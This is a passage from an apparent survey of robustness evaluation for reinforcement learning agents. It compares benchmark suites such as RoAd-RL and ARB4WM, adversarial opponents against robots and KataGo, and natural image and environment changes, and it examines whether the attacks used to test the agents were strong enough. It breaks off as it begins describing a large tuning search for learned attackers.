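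The baseline is TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains on normal physics. The other methods train in harder conditions:

- Domain randomisation draws new physics for every episode.
- M2TD3 trains against the worst physics it can find in the allowed range.
- RARL trains against an adversary that pushes the robot.
- NR-MDP trains against an adversary that mixes its own actions into the agent's.

To compare robots with different reward scales, Zouitine and colleagues convert each return v to

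(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|,

so that TD3 always scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 if it does better. The table gives averages over five robots, with ten trained agents per method.

| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

When the same agents are tested on the same tasks with the same code, M2TD3 has the best worst-case score and domain randomisation has the best average score. Researchers who share code still have to decide which score matters.

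The conversion also hides how certain each result is. On Ant, the step from 0 to 1 represents a rise in worst-case return from −124 to 2,323, which is much larger than the noise. On HumanoidStandup, it represents a rise from 64,577 to 71,901, with standard deviations across trained agents of 16,607 and 24,317. The standard error of that difference is about 9,300, more than the difference itself, yet the average weights both robots equally. Zouitine and colleagues warn that high variance rules out statistical conclusions in many environments.

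### ARB4WM, for agents with world models

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how their environment will change, and train on its predictions. Agents in the Dreamer family compress camera images into an internal state that they carry from step to step, so a false image can mislead them long after the attack has stopped.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four Dreamer-style agents on ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as walking and balancing a pole. They attacked the camera images with FGSM and ten-step PGD, using five different objectives:

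- shift the agent's action probabilities as far as possible, much as MAD does
- make its actions more random
- lower the critic's estimate of the current state's value
- push the internal state away from what it would have been
- widen the gap between the state the model predicted and the one it infers from the image

The score, nAUC, is the area under the curve of return against attack budget, divided by the range of budgets times a constant C:

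nAUC = area / ((ε_max − ε_min) · C).

C is 1,000 for the Control Suite, the highest possible return there, and 1 for MetaWorld, where the curve shows the success rate. Zhang, Tan and colleagues call this score "clean-normalized", but C doesn't depend on the agent's own return without an attack, so the score reflects skill as well as robustness. For example, Dreamer-Pro averages 859 on the Control Suite without an attack, so it would score only 0.86 there even if no attack had any effect.

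R2-Dreamer had the best average score on both sets of tasks, and Dreamer-Pro the worst. On the Control Suite, R2-Dreamer scored 0.819 under random noise but 0.421 under the attack on the model's predictions. The most damaging attack varied by agent and task. Lowering the value estimate was the strongest objective in 32 of the 80 combinations, and making actions more random was strongest in 28. Shifting the action probabilities was strongest in 12, so a suite with only that attack would have missed a stronger one in the other 68.

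The timing of the attack also affected scores. On four Control Suite tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.607 when the attack on the model's predictions altered every frame, 0.763 when it covered only the first half of the episode, and 0.826 when it covered only the second half. When the attack altered every fourth frame, R2-Dreamer scored 0.959, about the same as under random noise.

The suite also tests defences that clean up the image before the agent sees it. Compressing the image as a JPEG, or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, recovered part of the lost return when the attacker ignored the defence. Much of that benefit disappeared when the attacker accounted for the defence.

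### RoAd-RL and the area under the curve

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) is the closest of these projects to a general library for attacks on observations. It trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on two tasks: LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings, and Highway, where it drives in traffic using 25. It tested each of the six agents under every combination of four attack settings and eight defence settings, for a total of 192 configurations. The attack settings were no attack, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential readings at each step.

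They ran every configuration at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed. That comes to 600 episodes per configuration and 115,200 in total. The seeds appear to vary only the test episodes, because in the library's example the tester loads one trained agent and runs it with all three seeds. The results therefore probably describe six individual agents.

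The score is AUC-ε, the area under the curve of return against attack budget, divided by the area for the same agent without an attack or a defence. With straight lines between the tested budgets, and J(ε) for the return at budget ε, it is

AUC-ε = Σ ½ · [J(εₖ) + J(εₖ₊₁)] · (εₖ₊₁ − εₖ) / (ε_max · J₀),

where J₀ is the nominal return and the sum runs over neighbouring budgets, starting from zero. An agent that loses nothing scores 1.

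Wide gaps between budgets count for more than narrow ones. With RoAd-RL's five budgets, the return at zero gets 5% of the weight, and the others get 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%. The two largest budgets thus decide 65% of the score. Changing the largest budget can reverse a ranking, as in this made-up example:

| Agent | ε = 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | AUC-ε up to 0.025 | AUC-ε up to 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
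| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Agent B is better than agent A at every budget up to 0.025 but collapses at 0.05. If the test stops at 0.025, the weights for the first four budgets are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, and B wins easily. Adding the last budget puts A ahead. Neither ranking is wrong, but publishing the whole curve would show readers that B is the better choice against a weak attacker, which they couldn't tell from the scores alone.

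The next table gives the published AUC-ε values. Each cell lists the scores for FGSM, PGD and JSMA, in that order, or a single number if all three are the same. Smoothing averages the last three observations, and the median defence takes the median of the last five. Noise adds small random changes, and squeezing rounds each reading to 4 bits. Clipping pulls unusual readings back towards normal, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked clean.

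| Defence | LunarLander, DQN | LunarLander, PPO | LunarLander, SAC | Highway, DQN | Highway, PPO | Highway, SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.793 / 0.848 / 0.920 | 1.282 / 1.428 / 1.471 | 0.967 / 0.590 / 0.802 | 0.969 / 0.989 / 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.002 / 1.004 / 1.003 |
| Smoothing | 0.805 / 0.871 / 0.885 | 0.825 / 1.316 / 1.299 | 0.970 / 0.752 / 0.837 | 0.964 / 0.993 / 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.541 / 0.530 / 0.547 |
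| Median | 0.794 / 0.847 / 0.886 | 1.468 / 1.426 / 1.474 | 0.968 / 0.656 / 0.819 | 0.953 / 0.979 / 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.530 / 0.546 / 0.549 |
| Noise | 0.728 / 0.804 / 0.813 | 1.293 / 1.884 / 1.651 | 0.827 / 0.556 / 0.663 | 0.965 / 0.987 / 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.001 / 1.003 / 1.002 |
| Squeezing | 0.547 / 0.429 / 0.431 | 1.510 / 1.675 / 1.762 | 0.387 / 0.346 / 0.285 | 0.933 / 0.911 / 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.979 / 0.982 |
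| Clipping | −0.453 / −0.467 / −0.499 | −16.6 / −16.4 / −16.7 | −0.862 / −0.846 / −0.851 | 0.983 / 0.988 / 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.318 / 0.302 / 0.314 |
| Detector | −2.018 / −2.019 / −2.027 | −11.7 | −0.633 / −0.634 / −0.737 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.153 / 0.170 / 0.166 |

The most convincing result is that some defences do more harm than the attacks. Without a defence, FGSM lowers the DQN agent's score on LunarLander by about a fifth. With the detector, the score is about −2 under every attack, so the detector must cause nearly all the loss. This finding holds even if the attacks are weak, because a stronger attack could only lower the defended agent's score further.

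### Problems in the RoAd-RL results

Several other numbers in the table are questionable. For example, FGSM hurts the DQN agent on LunarLander more than PGD does (0.793 against 0.848), although PGD should be the stronger attack. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step is enough to push the observation into a region where the agent acts differently. That would explain why FGSM works well, but not why PGD does worse.

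A more likely cause is the step size. RoAd-RL's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 each, so a reading reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten steps. If the sign is reversed in three of them, the reading ends up at (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 of the budget, while FGSM always moves it the full distance. With larger steps, PGD could reach the edge even if the gradient sometimes changed sign. ARB4WM uses the same step size. Alternatively, PGD may have raised the loss more than FGSM did, but the resulting actions happened to be less harmful. Either way, 0.848 is not close to a worst case for this agent, because FGSM, a simpler attack, did more harm.

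The PPO agent on LunarLander scores above 1 under every attack, and its 1.884 under PGD with added noise is the highest value in the table. Mohan and colleagues rightly warn that this isn't robustness, because the agent plays little better than at random and small disturbances sometimes help it. AUC-ε also divides by the nominal return, so when that return is close to zero, ordinary fluctuations produce large scores. The nominal return in the test was probably much lower than the agent's best training average of 122.5. If it had been that high, the score of −16.6 with clipping would mean an average return of about −2,000. That is implausibly low, since in *RobustRLlib*, a newer library, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) list −214 for a random policy on a version of the same game.

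The PPO agent on Highway scores exactly 1.000 in every cell, even with the clipping and detector defences, which cut the SAC agent's score there to between 0.15 and 0.32. The simplest explanation is that the PPO agent acts the same way whatever it observes. Every configuration uses the same set of episode seeds, so such an agent would earn the same return in each. A bug that kept the altered observations from reaching the agent would produce the same scores. Counting how often the attacks changed the agent's action would help to distinguish these explanations. The PPO agent's best training average was higher than DQN's, 28.1 against 19.1, so if it does ignore its observations, Highway is a poor test of robustness to false ones.

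The scores for the defended agents are probably too high as well. RoAd-RL computes the attack from the observation and the agent's network before applying the defence, so the attack never takes the defence into account. Smoothing raises the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, which Mohan and colleagues count as a recovery of about 27%. But an attacker who knew about the smoothing could plan for the average of three observations, and ARB4WM's results suggest that part of the gain would disappear. RobustBench would not accept some of these defences, because rounding to 4 bits makes the gradient zero almost everywhere and adding noise makes the agent random.

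The agents don't all face the same threat. For agents that choose from a list of actions, the attack budget ε limits the change to each reading. For agents with continuous actions, such as SAC, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is a much tighter limit at the same ε. SAC scores 1.002 under FGSM on Highway and DQN scores 0.969, but this doesn't show that SAC is more robust, because its attacker was more tightly constrained. SAC's low score under PGD on LunarLander is more striking because it occurred despite the tighter limit.

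### What shared code fixes and what it leaves open

Readers can see all these problems because Mohan and colleagues published their settings and ran every agent through the same program. Anyone can change the step size and repeat the test. When each paper uses its own code, a reader may never learn that one version of PGD was weaker than another. Shared code also removes differences in how papers scale observations, count episodes and handle the end of an episode.

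But a mistake in shared code affects everyone who uses it. A coding error in a popular library could spread much further than the one Andam and colleagues found. If a weak version of the PGD attack became the standard, every agent tested with it would look more robust than it is, and the scores would still agree with each other. Researchers would also tune their agents to the standard attack. RobustBench guards against this by inviting outsiders to attack its entries in new ways.

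Researchers must also decide what to measure, even with a shared suite. A Hopper agent could get one score for changed friction in the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite and another for sensor noise in Robust-Gymnasium, and neither score would help predict its return under PA-AD. None of these projects reports a test in which a learned attacker such as SA-RL or PA-AD falsifies the agent's observations, even though those attacks produced the largest drops in return on the usual robots.

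Probably the most useful idea to copy from RobustBench is its column for the strongest known attack. A leaderboard for agents could list the lowest return anyone has achieved against each published agent, and lower that figure whenever a stronger attack appears. The entry for the ATLA agent on Ant would have dropped from 3,765 to 220 when PA-AD came out. This would work even without an equivalent of AutoAttack, as long as researchers release their trained agents. However, well-known agents would attract more attacks than obscure ones, so a high score might only mean that few people had tried to attack the agent.

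### Adoption so far

No suite for reinforcement learning has been adopted as widely as RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, though it criticises the leaderboard for leaving out ordinary, non-robust models. Schott and colleagues describe the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite and Robust-Gymnasium as new, with limited adoption. In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues still reported no widely adopted framework for adversarial reinforcement learning.

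RobustRLlib, from October 2026, addresses a different part of the problem by collecting 17 robust training methods in one place, two of which also limit safety violations. Chen and colleagues count four such methods evaluated in the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, four in Robust-Gymnasium, and none in RoAd-RL, whose defences only process the observations of ordinary agents. RobustRLlib's main experiments use five training seeds per method and 20 episodes per condition. Scores run from 0 for a weak reference, usually a random policy, to 100 for a strong one, so a poor agent can't look robust just because its performance has little room to fall.

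Across the library's main tests, robust methods beat ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the strongest. These tests mostly change the physics. Only four of the 273 test settings attack the agent's observations. All four use MAD on Hopper, with budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 each tested on agents that learn by interacting with the environment and on agents that learn from fixed data. So even the most complete library provides little evidence of how these methods would perform against a determined attacker who falsifies their observations.

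The closest thing to a common standard for that threat is still the informal protocol from 2020, which has no maintainer, leaderboard or agreed version of any attack.

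## The case for testing opponents and natural changes instead

Most of the scores described so far measure robustness to an attacker who can change an agent's observations directly, but only slightly. Few real attackers can do this. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't add noise to its camera image. Some researchers therefore prefer to test agents against hostile opponents, ordinary changes to the image, or rearranged surroundings. Such changes are often too large to fall within the set B(s) that bounded attacks and certificates cover.

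### Opponents that play by the rules

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that compete one-on-one. The games were a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling and You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The victims were published agents trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, meaning against earlier versions of their opponents.

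The attacker controls the opponent. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as in SA-RL, but here its actions are motor commands and it doesn't alter what the victim observes. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its network, and it received a reward only at the end of a game.

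In You Shall Not Pass, the best of five attackers won 86% of 1,000 games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The attacker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To find out why, they fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the attacker, although it lost 78% against the normal blocker, so the attacker must win through what the runner sees. An odd posture alone is not enough, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

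The attack was weaker in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses. The attacker knelt in the middle of the ring and had mixed success against three humanoid victims, doing worse than normal opponents against two of them. It did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 joint positions instead of 24), but four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

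Training the runners further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87% to about 10%. New attackers trained against the retrained runners then won at least as often as the first attacker had, this time by tripping them.

These tests are scored by the attacker's win rate, which, like the return under attack, can show that an agent is vulnerable but not that it is robust. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, gave attackers an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Their attacker won 83.91% of You Shall Not Pass games, more than Gleave's method did in their tests but less than the 86% reported in Gleave's original paper. Win rates from different papers are therefore no easier to compare than returns.

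Win rates are also meaningful only in games where one side's loss is the other's gain. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game without this property. An ordinary attacker did not collect any coins, so every victim scored zero, which doesn't distinguish good victims from bad ones. A method designed to prevent such self-sabotage still found a real weakness, cutting one victim's reward from 240 to 4.6.

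### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoid robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

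The attacker trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict replies during its own search, but it had no access to the network's weights or gradients. In a game it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

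Training against the version with that rule produced a second attacker, called "cyclic", which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval roughly 58% to 84%).

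The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Yet one member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The weakness seems to have lasted. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like someone who doesn't know the game.

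### Scoring by the cost of an attack

Win rate alone is a poor metric in Go, because someone could beat KataGo by training a better program for longer. Wang and colleagues therefore also report how much compute the attacker used, and check that the attacker loses to players KataGo would beat.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, turned this into a definition. A victim's training-compute robustness at level p is the least compute needed to train an attacker that

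- wins at least a share 1 − p of its games, and
- uses no more compute per move than the victim.

Dividing by the victim's training compute gives a score without units. At p = 50% this score can't exceed 1, because repeating the victim's training would produce an equal player. Testers can only find upper bounds on it, since an attack that needs less compute may exist. Published estimates of the ratio also differ. The cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's compute and Tseng and colleagues at 10%.

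The next table shows how well three kinds of defence worked. KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to a small share of its training games. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the updated KataGo. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused its vulnerability.

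| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's compute, as share of victim's | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | New cyclic | 13% | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | New cyclic | 9% | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% |
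| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 26% | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers used some kind of ring except the "gift" attacker, which found a different flaw. KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeated positions then stops it from recapturing.

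Each program trained against earlier attacks resisted them well but lost to new ones. The defences still had some effect. The separately trained attacker in the table won most games against a victim using 512 visits but almost none against one using 4,096, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at higher visit counts.

The transformer result is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs, because that attacker used far more compute than its victim. Most of that went into training the original attacker it was built from, and the extra training alone used about 73% as much compute as the victim. But even the original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

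A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, offers a plausible explanation. Rings can vary in size, shape and surroundings in a huge number of ways but rarely occur in self-play. Each attacker finds one or two kinds that KataGo handles badly and then doesn't explore others. This is a good reason to be cautious about later defences tested only against known attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a mixed network design cut its measure of vulnerability to the original cyclic attacker from 70.44% to 23.91%, but a new attacker might do much better.

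Robustness to small false observations probably predicts little about robustness to opponents or natural changes. KataGo saw the true board in every game, and a certificate for tiny changes to an observation doesn't cover an opponent who creates a completely new position. Direct evidence is scarce, since neither Gleave's team nor the two Go teams tested agents trained with methods such as SA or RADIAL. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the closest result. It tested CAMP, a defence against a different class of attack that manipulates the environment, and CAMP did nothing to stop adversarial agents.

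### Brightness, rotation and blur

Natural changes to an image need no opponent and no knowledge of the victim. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) applied six of them to Atari screens: altered brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, a change of perspective, blur, rotation, and a shift of one or two pixels. The brightness and contrast change replaces each pixel value s with αs + β.

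The score is the impact,

I = (S_clean − S_changed) / (S_clean − S_min),

where S_clean is the agent's score on normal screens, S_changed its score on altered ones, and S_min a fixed minimum for the game. An impact of 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse. In Pong, compression artefacts reduced an ordinary agent from 21 to −19.4. With a minimum of −21, the impact is 40.4/42 = 0.96.

These changes can be as harmful as a gradient attack. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees reduced an ordinary agent's score to 2, while a gradient attack reduced it to 15. The rotation was also a slightly smaller change than the attack, according to a measure of how different two images look to people.

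Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with SA-DDQN, a variant of SA-DQN, and RADIAL. The table gives the impact of each change.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
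| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This table doesn't support Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary agents are more robust to natural changes than adversarially trained ones. Nearly every agent's performance collapses, so most rows are no use for ranking them. The one large difference favours robust training, since blur in BankHeist barely affected SA-DDQN but ruined the ordinary agent's performance.

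The support for this comes from a second experiment that varied the strength of the changes. Brightness shifts (β) between 3.1 and 20 had almost no effect on an ordinary agent, but they made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse. This is a serious failure if it holds generally, and a surprising one. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the other settings suggest, a shift of 3.1 is barely larger than the 3/255 budget at which Oikarinen's SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents still scored a perfect 21 in Pong under PGD. Perhaps the agents or games differed, or perhaps PGD failed to find a very simple attack. Testing the published agents with a plain brightness shift would help settle this.

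Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training mainly protects agents against fine-grained patterns, because gradient attacks add mostly high-frequency detail, and that it leaves them exposed to broad changes such as brightness. The blur result fits this explanation, since blur removes fine detail. But compression also removes fine detail, and SA-DDQN and RADIAL had no clear advantage under compression. A good score under bounded attacks therefore doesn't reliably predict a good score under natural changes, and it is still uncertain whether it predicts a worse one.

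### Changes to the environment itself

An attacker can also hinder an agent by rearranging the objects near it. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) did this in Overcooked, a game in which one agent controls two cooks who make and serve soup. Before the episode starts, the attacker may make up to three changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter, so the attack's limit is counted in objects. Each change must be one that could occur in normal play.

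The attacker uses gradients to estimate how much each possible object would reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions, then combines the most promising ones. The metric is the average game score. The next table averages the published scores over six kitchen layouts.

| Training | No change | Random objects | Chosen objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
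| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT (Wang and Liu's method) | 418 | 249 | 164 |

A few misplaced onions and dishes severely degrade the ordinary agent's performance, even when placed at random. RADIAL, trained to withstand observation changes of up to 1/255, helps a little. It beat self-play under attack in five of the six layouts, but it lost a third of the normal score and still did far worse than agents trained on varied kitchens. BAT, which first teaches the agent to act sensibly in altered kitchens and then continues with reinforcement learning, did best on average.

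RADIAL's score under attack may be somewhat too high. In one layout, it scored 51 with the chosen objects and 48 with random ones. The difference is within the noise, but training that makes an agent's outputs less sensitive to small changes could also make gradients a poor guide to the effects of large ones.

A driving experiment compares false observations with real changes more directly. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the critic's gradient to find a nearby observation x′ with a lower estimated value:

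x′ = x − ε · ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖.

They then either showed x′ to the agent or moved the surrounding cars to match it. The agents trained with one of these attacks in light traffic and then drove in denser traffic, and the metric was their performance as density rose. Agents trained with moved cars did about as well as agents that had the same early training in light traffic and then trained in the dense traffic. Training with false observations from the critic didn't help, and training with an attack on the policy's outputs helped only slightly.

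The explanation is convincing. When a dangerous scene isn't real, nothing bad follows, so the agent learns that such scenes are safe, whereas it learns to cope with them if the cars really move. However, the researchers chose each method's attack strength by its results in the dense traffic used for the comparison, so the gain could be smaller when the roads aren't known in advance. The experiment also doesn't report how well the agents trained with false observations resisted such observations, so it compares training methods more than two scores for the same agent.

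### Changes that stay the same over time

An onion on a counter stays there until someone moves it, and a badly calibrated sensor is usually wrong in the same direction all day. An SA-RL attacker, by contrast, can push a reading up at one step and down at the next. A tester can rule out such jumps by adding a second limit to the usual budget:

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ η,

where δₜ is the change to the observation at step t and η the most it may vary between steps. On Hopper, with ε = 0.075 and η = 0.01, the attacker would need 15 steps to move a reading from one extreme to the other. With η = 0, the error is constant.

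The metric can still be the lowest return found. Every attack that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first, so an agent's worst-case return under the stricter rules can't be lower than under the usual ones. A certificate for the larger set of attacks therefore also holds under the stricter rules. A score under a trained attacker is a less certain lower bound, because the attacker may have missed a damaging constant error.

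Attacks that are consistent over time can also change how two agents rank. An agent with a memory might detect and ignore readings that jump about, but a slow drift looks much more like normal movement. Such an agent could lead under the usual attacks but not under consistent ones. The objects in Overcooked are also consistent over time, but they are far too large a change for the bounded result to apply.

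### The reply from those who use bounded attacks

The main argument for testing small bounded changes is that they are clearly defined. The set B(s) gives the worst-case return a precise meaning, two laboratories can run the same test on the same agent, and researchers can sometimes prove a guarantee using output bounds or smoothing. Tseng and colleagues partly concede this when they write that, unlike in image classification with a fixed budget, it is "not immediately obvious" what robustness means for a Go agent.

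Researchers have no agreed limit on the strength of natural changes. Korkmaz rotated BankHeist by 1.4 degrees, Pong by 3 and TimePilot by 5, and chose different brightness settings for each game. Such tests can show that an agent is fragile, but a researcher who can choose any strength can make almost any agent fail. The impact score also measures loss relative to each agent's own normal score, so an agent that falls from 100 to 60 has a higher impact than one that stays at 40, even though it still plays better.

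This reply is stronger against opponents than against natural changes. Researchers could agree on a range of brightness and contrast values and test every point on a grid, as the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite does with friction and mass. With 50 values for each, they would test 2,500 settings and wouldn't need to search for the worst image. The possibilities for three objects in a small kitchen also form a finite list. The customary limit of 1/255 is only a convention too, so what natural changes mainly lack is agreed limits. No such list exists for opponents, and the compute needed to find an opponent that wins will fall as attack methods improve.

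Even a precise test can be wrong for a particular use. Bounded attacks make sense for a robot whose sensor data an intruder could alter. But strangers who trade or play against a program can't alter its inputs directly and can only choose their own moves, so a trained opponent is much closer to the real threat.

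## Whether the attacks used were strong enough

Even when false observations are the right threat to test, an agent may earn a high return under attack either because it is robust or because the tester missed an attack that would have made it fail. Scores from two papers that use the same robot and perturbation budget are therefore comparable only if both teams searched hard enough for strong attacks.

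Researchers who work on image classifiers learned from repeated failures that a defence can seem robust because the attacks used to test it were weak. In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner examined defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. The method made networks so certain of their answers that the gradient of the usual loss, which gradient attacks follow, almost vanished. Carlini and Wagner computed gradients from the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities, and their attacks succeeded every time. Stronger attacks later broke 13 other defences. The attackers didn't need a larger budget, because they studied each defence and adapted the attack to it.

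### When one gradient step beats ten

Most Atari papers report the return under ten-step PGD. Liang and colleagues also tested the same agents against PA-AD and MinBest, which takes a single FGSM step to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The table gives their RoadRunner results at 3/255, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | Nominal | PGD, ten steps | MinBest, one step | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
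| Ordinary DQN | 45,527 | 0 | 2,985 | 203 |
| SA-DQN | 44,638 | 20,678 | 4,214 | 5,516 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,675 | 38,576 | 8,476 | 1,290 |
| WocaR-DQN | 44,156 | 38,720 | 10,545 | 8,239 |

PGD can reach any observation that FGSM can, so it was expected to do more damage, and it did against ordinary DQN. Against the three robust agents, however, single-step FGSM did far more damage than ten-step PGD. FGSM also did more damage to these agents in the other three games, though the difference in Pong was small. With image classifiers, this pattern is a known warning sign that the gradients are unreliable for finding strong attacks. PGD could also have done less damage because its step size was poor or because the wrong actions it caused were less harmful, as in the RoAd-RL results.

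Liang and colleagues found that increasing PGD from ten steps to 50 didn't reduce the robust agents' returns any further. But PGD had not found the worst case for RADIAL-DQN, whose return under PA-AD was a thirtieth of its return under PGD. Which agent looks better also depends on the attack. RADIAL-DQN's return is nearly 18,000 higher than SA-DQN's under PGD but more than 4,000 lower under PA-AD.

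### Restarting PGD from five points

PGD can also get stuck at a perturbation that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. A common remedy is to run it again from other random starting points. Ahmed (2026) tried this in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* on teams of four simulated robots that cross an 8-by-8 grid to reach their goals. The robots share one network, and each sees a 5-by-5 window around itself. The score is the fraction of robots that arrive within 64 steps.

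The study compares ordinary PPO with two robust methods. Adv-PPO trains on attacked observations with an SA-style penalty, and Adv-PPO+MACER adds a second penalty based on randomized smoothing. Ahmed ran ten-step PGD from five random starts and kept the lowest success rate of the five.

| Method | Budget 0.20 | Budget 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 79.2% | 68.3% |
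| Adv-PPO+MACER | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The restarts lowered success by 3 to 8 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. That is mildly reassuring, but each figure comes from 120 attempts (30 episodes with four robots). At a budget of 0.20, Adv-PPO+MACER had 99 arrivals and Adv-PPO had 95, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Another figure in the same paper gives more reason to doubt PGD than the restarts do. According to the introduction, a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.20 cut the ordinary team's success from 95.8% to 2.5%. Five runs of PGD at that budget left it at 72.5%. If both figures are right, PGD missed a far more damaging attack that takes one step to compute, even with four extra starting points. But the introduction may attribute the 2.5% to the wrong attack, because it is the lowest result across 21 test settings, some of which add random noise or drop parts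 of the observation. Restarts can show whether PGD is optimising its objective well, but not whether that objective leads to the most harmful attack.

### 2,328 attackers for one agent

Learned attackers need careful tuning. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a much larger tuning search than those in earlier papers. They trained PPO agents with eight robust methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Every agent had the same small network and 2 million training steps, and the attackers had the usual budgets.

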